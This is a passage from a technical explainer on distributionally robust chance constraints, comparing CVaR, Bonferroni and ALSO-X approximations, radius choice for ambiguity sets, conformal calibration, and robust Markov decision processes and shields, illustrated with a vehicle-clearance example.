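The CVaR constraint gives the same optimum as the exact constraint if no record is harmful at that optimum, because the two constraints differ only in how they treat harmful records. This is always the case when ε ≤ 1/N, since a single harmful record then violates the robust constraint. The computation is therefore easiest for very small caps. With a cap of 1 in 10,000, like the one in Dalrymple's sample specification, engineers with up to 10,000 records can drop the yes-or-no variables. The remaining difficulty is that every record must be at least 10,000θ from harm.

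Under a moment set, the CVaR constraint is exact for a different reason. The lurching vehicle from the second section had an error of 12.93 on exactly 1% of its passes. The worst 1% of its errors are all equal, so their average is also 12.93, and a clearance of 12.93 satisfies both the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint. No other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a higher average in its worst 1%. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem extended this to several safety conditions at once. They combine the conditions into one by taking the largest of the weighted losses, and prove that the CVaR constraint is then exact for sets with a known mean and covariance if the weights are optimal. But choosing the weights and the decision together is still a non-convex problem.

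### Bonferroni and ALSO-X

Engineers can also split the risk level among several safety conditions. If the first condition fails with probability at most 0.6% and the second with probability at most 0.4%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 1%. This bound, called Bonferroni's inequality, holds however the failures are related. When the uncertainty affects only the limits of linear conditions, each condition becomes a linear inequality with a fixed extra margin that engineers compute in advance, so the problem is very easy to solve.

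Splitting the cap is too conservative when the conditions fail together. Suppose the vehicle passes two obstacles on a narrow road, with a clearance of 0.8 at each. On 0.7% of trips it drifts by 1 the whole way and hits both, and on all other trips it doesn't drift. The harm probability is 0.7%, which a 1% cap allows. But each obstacle needs a share of at least 0.7%, and the two shares would add up to 1.4%, so no split works. With CVaR, 70% of the worst 1% of cases are 0.2 inside the harmful region and 30% are 0.8 outside it, which averages to 0.10 outside, so the decision passes for radii up to 0.001.

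Now suppose the road leaves only 0.6 of room at the first obstacle and plenty at the second, and the drift happens only at the first. The harm probability is still 0.7%. The decision easily satisfies the Bonferroni constraints if nearly all of the 1% is assigned to the first obstacle. But the CVaR average is now 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.10, so the decision fails the CVaR constraint at every radius.

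Both cases follow constructions by Chen and colleagues, who use them to prove that neither approximation dominates the other for Wasserstein balls. For moment sets, CVaR with the best weights is always at least as good.

Ahmed and co-workers (2017) and Jiang and Xie (2022) proposed ALSO-X. It sets a limit on the cost and solves a convex problem to find the decision with the smallest worst-case average violation within that limit. It then checks this decision against the exact robust constraint, lowers the limit if the decision passes or raises it if not, and repeats. For the vehicle with the recorded skid, a larger clearance always reduces the average violation, so ALSO-X tries one clearance after another and reaches the exact value of 2.35.

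ALSO-X fails when the decision with the smallest average violation is bad. Suppose the vehicle's position must be above one uncertain limit and below another. The upper limit is always 1, and the lower limit is −1 except on a few trips, when it is also 1. At position 1 the vehicle never exceeds either limit, so the average violation in the records is zero. But it touches the upper limit on every trip, which counts as harm. ALSO-X returns this position at every budget and so never finds a permitted decision, although the vehicle could drive at 0.9 and fail only on the few bad trips. In this example, CVaR and Bonferroni are both exact in the limit of many records.

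Jiang and Xie showed that ALSO-X is at least as tight as CVaR for type-∞ balls. Chen and colleagues show that this does not hold for type-1 balls, and that each of the three approximations can be arbitrarily far from the optimum. Their examples are built to make one method fail, so they don't show how far from optimal the methods are on an ordinary problem. Since all three approximations are safe, the simplest remedy is to run each of them and, among the decisions that pass the exact test, keep the one with the best objective value.

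### When a neural network decides what counts as harm

Everything so far assumes that the engineers can compute the distance from a record to the harmful region. For a linear condition, this takes one division. Suppose instead that a neural network in the world model predicts the gap that will remain between vehicle and obstacle from the planned route x and the conditions ξ, and that harm occurs when the gap is zero or less. The harmful region is then the set of conditions for which the network's output is zero or negative, and it can have a very complicated shape.

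Many networks consist of units that output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. This function is also why the exact program above needed yes-or-no variables. Calculating a distance exactly therefore takes up to one such variable for every unit in the network, and the engineers have to repeat the calculation for each record. With 100 records and 1,000 units, a single check can involve 100 mixed-integer programs with 1,000 yes-or-no variables each, so checking, which was the easy task, also becomes a hard search.

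The engineers can instead use certified lower bounds on the distances to harm. If the predicted gap changes by at most K when the conditions move by a distance of 1, then a record with predicted gap g is at least g/K from harm. The partial-sum test is still sound with these shorter distances, because a decision that passes with them also passes with the true ones. However, a provable K is often much too large. One way to get it is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. If the bounds for ten layers are each 1.5 times too large, K is about 58 times too large and every distance is about 58 times too short.

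Alternatively, the engineers can search for harmful conditions near each record, for instance by following the network's gradient. The distance to any harmful point they find is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. The nearest one may be closer, so this method can make a decision look safer than it is. The table applies both methods to the example with 100 records and a 5% risk level.

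| Distances used in the test | Five smallest | Largest radius at which the decision passes |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.030 |
| Certified bounds, half the true distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Results of a search, 50% too long | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.045 |

At a radius of 0.04, the search results give a worst-case harm probability of 4.7%, so the decision appears to satisfy the cap. But if the sixth record is really 1.2 from harm, the true worst case is 5.8%. Random sampling around each record can also miss nearby harm. If harm occupies a millionth of the neighborhood, 10,000 random points have only about a 1% chance of hitting it. Searches like these can prove that a decision is unsafe, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it is safe.

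Sampling works better with KL and chi-squared balls, which don't require the engineers to compute distances. They only need to check that the harm probability under the reference distribution is at most the adjusted risk level ε′, which they can do by drawing conditions from the model and running the network. If n independent runs produce no harm, the harm probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In the vehicle example with a real standard deviation of 1.3, ε′ was 0.00025 for the chi-squared ball, so the engineers would need about 12,000 harmless runs. For the KL ball, ε′ was 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so they would need about 3.2 million.

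These numbers are for a decision that the planner chose without seeing the runs. A planner that tests many decisions on the same runs may pick one that passes only by chance. The engineers can again use Bonferroni's inequality to correct for this. To cover 1,000 candidate decisions at once, they divide the allowed 5% error by 1,000, which raises the number of runs needed for the chi-squared test from 12,000 to about 40,000. If the planner adjusts the decision continuously, there is no such list of candidates, so the engineers need fresh runs for the final check.

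None of this accounts for errors in the network's predictions. If the network predicts a gap of 2 on a pass where the vehicle would really collide, even an exact distance to the network's harmful region is wrong. The engineers can include these errors in the constraint by recording e, the real gap minus the predicted gap, on past passes and treating e as the uncertain quantity. For a fixed route with predicted gap g, harm then means g + e ≤ 0. The distance from a recorded error eᵢ to harm is g + eᵢ, or zero if that is negative, so the check is again easy and exact, however complicated the network is. This assumes that the network's errors on the chosen route resemble its recorded errors, up to the radius.

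## Choosing the radius of the ambiguity set

In the vehicle example, the radius was always just large enough to include the real distribution. In practice, engineers don't know that distribution, so they have to set the radius from records, tests or judgement. Theorems give a radius for statistical error, but the radius for structural error is an assumption.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

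The most direct rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with confidence 1 − β. This means that if the engineers repeated the data collection many times and built a ball each time, at least a fraction 1 − β of the balls would contain the true distribution. When the ball contains it, the robust constraint limits the true probability of harm for every decision, as the first section explained.

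The engineers now have to choose two small probabilities, ε and β. The risk level ε is the most the probability of harm can be if the ball contains the true distribution. β is the chance that the records are unrepresentative enough for the ball to miss the true distribution, in which case the probability of harm has no guaranteed limit. Averaged over both cases, the probability of harm is at most ε + β, so a 1% risk level with 95% confidence guarantees only 6% overall. The radius grows very slowly as β shrinks, so high confidence requires only a slightly larger ball.

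For the type-1 Wasserstein distance, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn took the radius from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. Suppose ξ consists of K uncertain quantities and the engineers have N independent records from its true distribution. Suppose also that this distribution has light tails, meaning that E[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)] ≤ A for some a > 1 and some number A. In the form that Kuhn and colleagues give, the radius

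θ = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(K, 2))

is then enough once N ≥ ln(c₁/β)/c₂. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and K, and the case K = 2 needs a more complicated formula.

The engineers have to assume a value for A, which limits how large rare errors can be. Suppose the vehicle slides 1,000 units toward the obstacle once in 100,000 passes. About 95% of data sets with 5,000 passes contain no slide, yet the slides alone put the true distribution about 0.01 away from such data sets in the type-1 distance and more than 3 away in the type-2 distance.

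Even without slides, the radius is larger than one might hope. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means. With 5,000 passes and standard normal errors, the mean of the recorded errors differs from the true mean by more than 0.028 in 5% of data sets, so 95% coverage requires a radius of at least 0.028. At a 1% risk level, the worst 1% of recorded errors must then lie at least 2.8 from the obstacle on average, so the clearance must be at least 5.4. If the engineers knew that the errors were normal, a clearance of about 2.4 would be enough.

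### The effect of dimension

For K of 3 or more, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/K), so halving it takes 2ᴷ times as much data.

| Uncertain quantities K | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the radius | Records needed if the engineers start with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.12 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5.2 billion |

This rate is essentially the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't help much. The empirical distribution puts all its probability on N points, and all the probability in a continuous distribution has to be moved to those points, which are far apart in ten dimensions. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Even without overlapping, 1,000 balls of radius 0.46 would only just fill the cube's volume, and most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume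 lies near its surface. The average distance from a point in the cube to the nearest of 1,000 records is therefore at least 0.41, wherever the records are. With a million records it is still at least 0.2.

At a 1% risk level, a radius of 0.41 requires the 1% of records closest to harm to be an average distance of 41 from it, but no two points in the cube are more than 3.2 apart.

The same problem arises in control engineering. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a radius for a controller by bounding two error terms separately and adding the bounds, but notes that the result may be overly conservative in practice.

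### Smaller radii with narrower guarantees

According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), covering the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for a performance guarantee, and the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster with the sample size N than the radius needed for coverage. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) explains that coverage-based radii are pessimistic because they ignore the loss function. Two approaches use the loss function to reach a radius of order N^(−1/2), but they guarantee something other than coverage.

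In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), Blanchet, Kang and Murthy use the smallest ball that contains, with the chosen confidence, at least one distribution under which the truly optimal decision is optimal. This needn't be the true distribution. For example, the point with the smallest average squared distance to ξ is the mean, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with the right mean. The smallest change that produces one is to shift all the records by the error in their average. For 1,000 records from the ten-dimensional cube, this shift is typically about 0.03, compared with the radius of 0.41 or more needed to cover the true distribution.

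The result is a confidence region for the best decision. It doesn't bound harm, because a distribution with the right mean can still have far too few errors beyond the obstacle. The method also doesn't work for harm indicators, which equal 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that the method identifies the best decision by the first-order optimality condition, which means that the average slope of the loss is zero at that decision. A harm indicator has zero slope everywhere except at its jump, where it has no slope, so the condition can't single out a decision.

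The other approach comes much closer to what a harm bound needs. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that with high probability, and for all decisions at once,

true expected loss ≤ worst-case expected loss over the ball + remainder,

where the radius is of order N^(−1/2) and the remainder of order 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for finite samples, whereas the rate for the method of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy is a large-sample result with the dimension held fixed. The true distribution may lie well outside Gao's ball. With type 1, the ball adds at most the radius times the steepest slope of the loss to the average recorded loss. Chance errors in that average also scale with the slope and shrink like N^(−1/2), so the addition can cover them.

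Gao's theorem requires a loss of limited steepness for type 1, and one whose slope changes gradually for type 2. A harm indicator is infinitely steep at its jump and meets neither condition. The engineers can replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a strip of width w in front of the harmful region. The ramp is never below the indicator and its slope is 1/w, so if Gao's other conditions hold,

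harm probability ≤ average value of the ramp over the records + θ/w + remainder.

The strip has to be more than 100θ wide to meet a 1% cap. This is the usual margin θ/ε, but θ no longer worsens as sharply with dimension. The remainder also has to fit under the cap, which may take a lot of data when ε is small.

For a linear safety condition, projection is an alternative that handles the jump directly. Harm depends only on the single number ξᵀx, so the ambiguity set only has to cover the distribution of that number for each x the planner might choose. Kuhn and colleagues report that such projections give a rate of N^(−1/2) for linear prediction models. If the outcome depends on k > 2 combinations of the uncertain quantities, the rate is N^(−1/k). This shortcut is usually unavailable for a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

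Engineers can also use small radii for divergence sets around the records if they give up coverage. With a chi-squared radius of 3.84/N, the worst case is the recorded harm frequency plus 1.96 standard errors, which is the textbook confidence limit for one fixed decision. For N = 5,000, this lowers the permitted frequency from 1% to 0.76%. But as before, the bound is zero if no record is harmful.

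### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

People often choose the radius by cross-validation, as Gao notes. They divide the records into, say, five parts. For each candidate radius, they compute a decision from four parts and count how often it would have caused harm in the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then keep the smallest radius whose harm frequency is within the cap.

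In the bootstrap, the engineers instead draw N records with replacement from their N records, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They do this thousands of times, compute a decision from each resample, and choose a radius at which the worst-case bound holds on the original records in, say, 95% of cases. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists both methods among the more adaptive alternatives to concentration bounds, which can be conservative.

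An experiment from October 2026 shows how such a check works when harm is common. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) applies a 10% risk level to a quadratic problem with uncertain coefficients, and tests the solutions for several radii on 100,000 fresh samples in each of 20 runs. On the original samples, every solution satisfied the constraint at least 95% of the time. On fresh samples, only radii of 0.3 or more reached the required 90% on average. The paper concludes that the radius should be as large as possible for good out-of-sample performance, although the objective value worsens steeply as the radius grows. The experiment is more useful as a warning about in-sample checks than as a method for choosing the radius, because engineers who can draw 100,000 fresh samples from the true distribution hardly need a Wasserstein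 ball.

Holdout validation and bootstrapping both fail when harm is rare. Suppose the probability of harm is capped at 1 in 10,000 per pass and the engineers hold out 1,000 passes. A decision that exactly meets the cap causes no harm in 90% of such validation sets, and one that causes harm at five times the capped rate causes none in about 61%, so a radius of zero will often look as good as any other. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because its samples contain only events that are already in the records.

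Even when harm is frequent enough to count, choosing the smallest radius within the cap tends to give a radius that is too small. Suppose the cap is 1%, the validation set has 1,000 passes, and the clearance grows smoothly with the radius. The engineers choose the smallest radius at which no more than 10 validation passes are harmful. The true probability of harm then exceeds 1% about 58% of the time, because the rule favors radii at which the harm count is low by chance. If they permit only 4 harmful passes, this falls to about 3%.

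Tuning the radius for performance makes the bias worse. The engineers might choose the radius that gives the shortest average travel time on held-out data, with a penalty for collisions. If those data contain no collisions, the penalty never applies, and they choose on travel time alone. A final check on fresh data reveals the problem only if there are enough data to include collisions.

### An allowance for structural error

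Engineers might not need an ambiguity set if statistical error were the only problem. Hota and colleagues describe the scenario approach, which looks for a decision that is safe in every record. With enough records from the true distribution, such a decision satisfies the ordinary chance constraint with high probability. They use Wasserstein balls because records may be few or may come from a different distribution. They left open how the finite-sample guarantees of the two approaches compare.

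Coverage theorems give no guarantee when the records come from another distribution. Fournier and Guillin's theorem assumes independent draws from the true distribution, and dry passes are draws from the dry-road distribution. Suppose rain widens the errors to a standard deviation of 1.3, which puts the wet-road distribution at a type-1 distance of 0.239. With 50 dry passes, 95% coverage requires a radius of at least 0.28, and the ball may include the wet-road distribution by luck. With 5,000 dry passes, a radius below 0.1 is enough to cover the dry-road distribution, and the ball excludes the wet-road one.

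The engineers can add an allowance to the radius for the change from dry to wet roads. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the records to the wet-road distribution is at most the distance from the records to the dry-road distribution plus the distance from the dry-road distribution to the wet-road distribution. The statistical radius covers the first distance and shrinks with more data, but the allowance for the second has to stay fixed. Gao cites several studies of changed environments that use a fixed radius.

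The company can base the allowance on earlier gaps between model and deployment. Suppose it has used the world model at 19 sites and measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and recorded errors at each one. If the next site is like a random draw from the same pool, each of the 20 sites is equally likely to have the largest gap, so the largest of the 19 known gaps is big enough for the new site with 95% probability. The sample size here is the number of sites. Extra passes at each site don't increase it, but they do make the measured gaps more accurate. This matters because with 50 passes per site, even a perfect model would typically have a measured gap of about 0.18.

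A new kind of system may have no earlier sites, so the engineers have to rely on expert judgement. Hardly anyone has an intuition for Wasserstein distances, so it is better to ask the experts what might change. Suppose they say that on wet roads the errors could be 30% wider and drift by 0.3 toward the obstacle. This moves the distribution by a type-1 Wasserstein distance of 0.35, which could serve as the allowance. But the conversion loses most of what the experts said. A type-1 ball of radius 0.35 requires a clearance of about 38 at a 1% risk level, while the normal distributions they described require only 3.32. If experts can describe the possible changes, the engineers should usually build the set directly from those descriptions, although experts can only describe changes they have thought of.

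### Conformal calibration of model error

Conformal prediction generalizes the argument about the 19 sites. The engineers run the system on n calibration tasks and give each a score, such as the largest gap between predicted and actual position. They choose a miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that every order of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely, its score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. This bound holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

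With 100 tasks and α = 10%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. The smallest miss rate that 100 tasks can support is 1/101, or just under 1%. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 tasks.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies this to robots whose planner relies on an inaccurate model. Each task is a random map with five circular obstacles, a starting point and a goal. The score is the largest distance between the planned and actual paths, over all control sequences that would succeed in the model. The planner then treats every obstacle as wider and the goal as smaller by the threshold.

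The experiments used a simulated vehicle that moves 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicts, and a simulated quadrotor drone that is subject to random disturbances and has a neural network as its model. Each version had 100 calibration tasks and 100 test tasks, with target success rates from 30% to 90%. The actual paths stayed within the threshold more often than the target required. For the drone, the share of returned plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% at the lowest target to 100% at the highest, compared with about 55% for a planner that made no allowance for model error.

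This result falls short of a guarantee for two reasons. First, the score in theory covers every control sequence that works in the model, so the threshold holds whichever one the planner chooses. But nobody can run them all, so the researchers ran ten per task, and the planner may pick one with a larger error. Second, they counted success only among tasks for which the planner found a plan. If α is 10% and the planner finds plans for half of the tasks, up to 20% of those plans could fail without violating the conformal bound. The observed success rates suggest that neither problem was serious in these tests, but even 100 successes out of 100 rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

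In Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, the conformal thresholds form a band around the predicted path, and a verifier checks whether any state inside the band is unsafe. They trained policies in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drone flight, with 1,000 trajectories for calibration and another 2,000 for verification. If a share v of the N verification trajectories passes the check, their lower bound on the probability of safety is

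(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

With their settings of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound on safety is 83% even if every trajectory passes. The policies may be much safer than that, but a 17% limit on harm is much looser than the 1% in the vehicle example. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, their method still gave a useful bound after 50 steps, while none of the five rival methods gave one beyond 20. Two rivals matched it in some drone tests, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly in place.

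### Averages over tasks

Natraj and colleagues state that their probability "is not a per-task guarantee". It is an average over random tasks, so the failures can all fall on one kind of task. Suppose 92 of 100 calibration tasks are on dry roads, with scores below 1, and 8 are on ice, with scores around 10. At α = 10%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which comes from a dry road. The average is still correct, but the vehicle has almost no protection on ice, and the 10% does not limit the failure rate for someone who drives only on icy roads.

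Ma and colleagues' theorem assumes coverage of at least 1 − α from every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction, as they describe it earlier, provides this coverage only on average over starting states. Their overall bound needs only a small correction: subtracting α from the share of verified starts instead of multiplying the share by 1 − α. But the bound can't guarantee that a particular starting state is safe. If the engineers know which kinds of task matter, they could calibrate separately for each, using at least 99 icy runs for a 1% miss rate on ice.

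A conformal threshold also differs from the radius of an ambiguity set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) converts the conformal correction into a length and suggests it as a starting point for choosing a radius, but warns that this length doesn't certify that the ball contains the true distribution. For the vehicle with 5,000 dry passes and a 1% miss rate, the correction changes the clearance by less than 0.01, while covering the whole distribution added at least 2.8. The conformal clearance is much smaller because it only has to limit the average harm probability of one rule for choosing the clearance, while the ball has to limit harm for every decision the planner might prefer.

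Exchangeability is also an assumption about structural error. Instead of guessing the size of the next gap, we assume that the next task resembles the earlier ones, and a planner that seeks out unusual situations can make that assumption false. Since the records can't show whether it will hold, it helps to report the largest radius at which a decision still satisfies the chance constraint. In the earlier example with 100 recorded outcomes and a 5% risk level, this radius was 0.03. A reviewer who knows that the model has been off by 0.1 at several earlier sites can reject the decision without knowing what the next site will be like.

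## Robust harm bounds for models that predict many steps

The vehicle in the earlier sections passes one obstacle. Most policies act many times, and every action brings another chance of harm. If the collision probability is 0.1% at each of 100 obstacles, the vehicle hits at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. If the engineers can only guarantee that the collision probability is at most 0.2% at each obstacle, whatever happened before, their bound for the whole trip is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%.

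Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − δ)ⁿ, for a world model that may be wrong at each step, has the same form. It counts every model error, even a harmless one, as a loss of the guarantee, so it requires no information about what the errors might be. The limit of 0.2% counts only collisions, but to set it the engineers must know how much model errors can raise the collision probability.

### Robust Markov decision processes

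A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of repeated decisions. It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces each distribution with an ambiguity set, written 𝒫(s, a) for action a in state s. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the theory in 2005.

To find the worst-case harm probability, the engineers start at the end and work backward. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With k steps left, a harmful state keeps the value 1, and every other state s has

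Vₖ(s) = min over a of sup { E[Vₖ₋₁(s′)] : s′ has distribution P, P in 𝒫(s, a) }.

The supremum is the most future harm that an adversary could cause by choosing the distribution of the next state s′. The minimum selects the action that makes this harm smallest. To check a given policy, the engineers replace the minimum with the policy's action.

Suppose the vehicle can take a short road with 100 obstacles or a detour with 150. The estimated collision probability is 0.1% at every obstacle, which gives 9.5% for the short road and 13.9% for the detour, so an ordinary planner takes the short road. But the engineers know the detour much better, so their upper limit per obstacle is 0.11% there and 0.2% on the short road. With one obstacle left on the short road, the worst case is 0.2%. With two left, it is 0.2% plus 0.2% of the remaining 99.8%, or 0.3996%, and it reaches 18.1% for all 100. The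 same calculation gives 15.2% for the detour, so a robust planner takes the detour. A likelihood-ratio ball with one common radius could never reverse the ranking. It can reverse here because each state and action has its own set, which can be wider where data are scarce.

Long trips also make the choice of ambiguity set matter more. To keep the probability of harm over 100 obstacles within 1%, the vehicle has to keep the probability at each obstacle within about 0.01%. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the real standard deviation is 1.3 and each set is just large enough to contain the real distribution.

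| Ambiguity set at each obstacle | Clearance for one obstacle | Clearance at each of 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| Normal distributions only | 3.02 | 4.83 |
| Chi-squared | 3.48 | 5.44 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | 5.65 | 33.9 |
| KL | 4.76 | 40.7 |
| Known mean and standard deviation | 12.93 | 130 |

The real distribution requires 4.83. The chi-squared ball requires only slightly more, but the KL ball, which was tolerable for one obstacle, now requires more than eight times as much. At such a small cap, the worst distribution in the KL ball makes collisions more likely by a factor of at least 10^350.

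### An adversary that chooses afresh

The recursion assumes that the adversary chooses a new distribution at every state and action, and that no choice restricts any other. This assumption is called rectangularity because the allowed combinations form a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. With rectangularity, the worst future from a given state is the same however the vehicle got there, so the engineers can compute it once and reuse it throughout the recursion.

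Rectangularity is a sensible assumption if conditions can change between one obstacle and the next, but it can overstate the harm when the model has a single fixed parameter wrong. Suppose a steady crosswind blows all day from an unknown side, and the 100 obstacles alternate between left and right. The collision probability is 0.2% at each obstacle on the downwind side and practically zero at the others. Whichever way the wind blows, 50 obstacles are on the downwind side, so the harm probability for the trip is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%. Under rectangularity, the adversary can turn the wind before every obstacle so that all 100 are downwind, and the bound is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18.1%.

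There is no overstatement if changing the parameter in one direction makes every step worse. For example, if the standard deviation is unknown but between 1 and 1.3, the adversary would choose 1.3 at every obstacle anyway.

Bounding each probability separately also overstates the harm when the estimation errors are independent. Suppose the engineers estimated each of the 100 collision probabilities separately, as 0.1% with a standard error of 0.05%. An upper limit two standard errors above each estimate is 0.2%, and using that limit for all 100 again gives a bound of 18.1% for the trip. But independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of the 100 probabilities, estimated at 10%, has a standard error of only 0.5%. The sum is therefore very probably below 11%, and the harm probability for the trip below 10.4%.

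Rectangularity also removes any benefit from learning during the trip. After passing a few obstacles, a vehicle could work out which way a steady wind is blowing and adjust its path. If the adversary can change the wind's direction at will, the earlier obstacles provide no information about the wind at the next one.

Requiring the adversary to keep its choices consistent can make the computation intractable. Suppose 50 yes-or-no facts about the roads are fixed but unknown, and the vehicle takes one of many routes at random. Each route is dangerous if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "fact 7 is true" or "fact 12 is false". Rectangularity lets the adversary give different answers on different routes, so it can make every route dangerous. If the answers have to be consistent, the engineers must find the set of answers that makes the most routes dangerous, out of about 10¹⁵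 possibilities. This is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, computing the worst case is NP-hard in general, even for a fixed policy. They also studied a weaker condition, under which the adversary chooses separately for each state, but must make one choice that applies to all the actions there. The recursion still works under this condition, although the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

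### A harm budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a robust Markov decision process to shield an agent that learns by trial and error. The shield limits the agent's actions both during and after training, and enforces a robust constraint over the whole run. The adversary can choose a new distribution after every history and for every action, so the sets are rectangular.

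Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a shield that gives the agent a budget for its total probability of harm, say 1%. A fixed limit on the harm probability of each action would let the total grow with every step. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that might follow. The shield allows the action and these budgets only if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no more than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least an upper bound on the worst-case probability of harm from that state under the best policy. A harmful state therefore needs a budget of 100%.

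For example, suppose an action leads to a crowded road with an estimated probability of 10% and to an empty one otherwise. With budgets of 5.5% for the crowded road and 0.5% for the empty one, the average is exactly 1%. But if the ambiguity set allows a 20% probability of the crowded road, the average could be 1.5%, so the shield rejects this choice. The agent could lower the budget for the crowded road to 3%, which brings the worst-case average back to 1%.

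The budget never rises on average from one step to the next, and it must equal 100% when harm occurs, so the probability of harm over the whole run can't exceed the initial budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, the shield is hardly stricter than necessary. For every policy that is safe under all the allowed distributions, the shield permits one that earns nearly the same reward.

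The sets are built from data by sampling each action in each state and computing a confidence interval for the probability of every next state. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true probabilities at once, in which case the shield's guarantee applies to the true process.

Transitions that never appear in the data can make the harm bound much looser. Suppose there are 10,000 possible transitions, so that each interval gets a ten-thousandth of the allowed 5% error. Even after 20,000 samples, the upper limit on the probability of an unobserved transition is about 0.065%. If every step could lead to a disaster with that probability, the bound over 100 steps would be 6.2%. To avoid this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. The second assumption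 excludes any accident rarer than that minimum. They also draw their samples from a simulator, and the intervals don't cover differences between the simulator and the real environment.

### A new certificate at every step

A safety filter lets a fast but unsafe policy act until a backup policy has to take over. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents DRS-gatekeeper, a filter that bounds the harm probability over a type-∞ Wasserstein ball. At each step, the filter simulates many random futures for each of a range of times at which the backup policy could take over. It then selects the latest time for which it can certify that the harm probability stays within the cap.

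The ball contains distributions of the entire noise sequence, including errors in the vehicle's perception of the obstacles. In a type-∞ ball of radius β, the adversary can move each simulated sequence by at most β. If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance the noise moves, the adversary can cause harm only in simulations whose margin was Lβ or less. The worst-case harm probability is therefore at most the probability of such a margin under the reference distribution. DRS-gatekeeper estimates this probability by counting the simulations with such a margin.

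The steps share this ball's radius, so a larger shift in the noise at one step leaves less room for shifts at the others, which means the ball isn't rectangular. If the engineers measure distances by Euclidean length, shifting the noise by 0.1 at each of 100 steps requires a radius of 1. The computation stays easy because each candidate plan is fixed before the simulations start and the filter needs only an upper bound on the worst case.

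The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true distribution lies in the ball, and the engineers know its radius.
- They know a valid L.
- They have a backup policy that keeps the vehicle in a safe region forever with high probability.

With a chosen confidence, any plan the filter certifies then keeps the total probability of harm within the cap for any number of steps.

But the filter issues a new certificate at each step, and the vehicle may then follow a slightly different plan. Each certificate allows the full risk level again, whereas the shield passes on only what is left of its risk budget. Cherenson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each use of the filter and that the uncertainty compounds over repeated uses. They suggest using a smaller risk level at each step, which would make the filter more conservative. Keeping the total risk over 100 uses to at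 most 1% in this way would require each certificate to guarantee a risk of at most 0.01%. Even at 95% confidence, that takes about 30,000 harmless simulations for every candidate plan, compared with 1,000 in their vehicle tests.

Tests with a simulated vehicle show the difference between using the filter once and using it throughout a trip. When Cherenson and colleagues ran the filter once in each of 100 trials, its plan met the cap at least 94% of the time, above the required 90%. When they ran it throughout the trip with a cap of 5% and a radius of 0.01, 3 of 25 trips failed. With a cap of 1%, one trip still failed, and the vehicle never reached its goal because the backup policy was always in control.

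### Bounding the next states themselves

A planner can work with a set of possible next states instead of a set of distributions, and require every state in the set to be safe. The only probability involved is then the chance that the real state falls outside the set.

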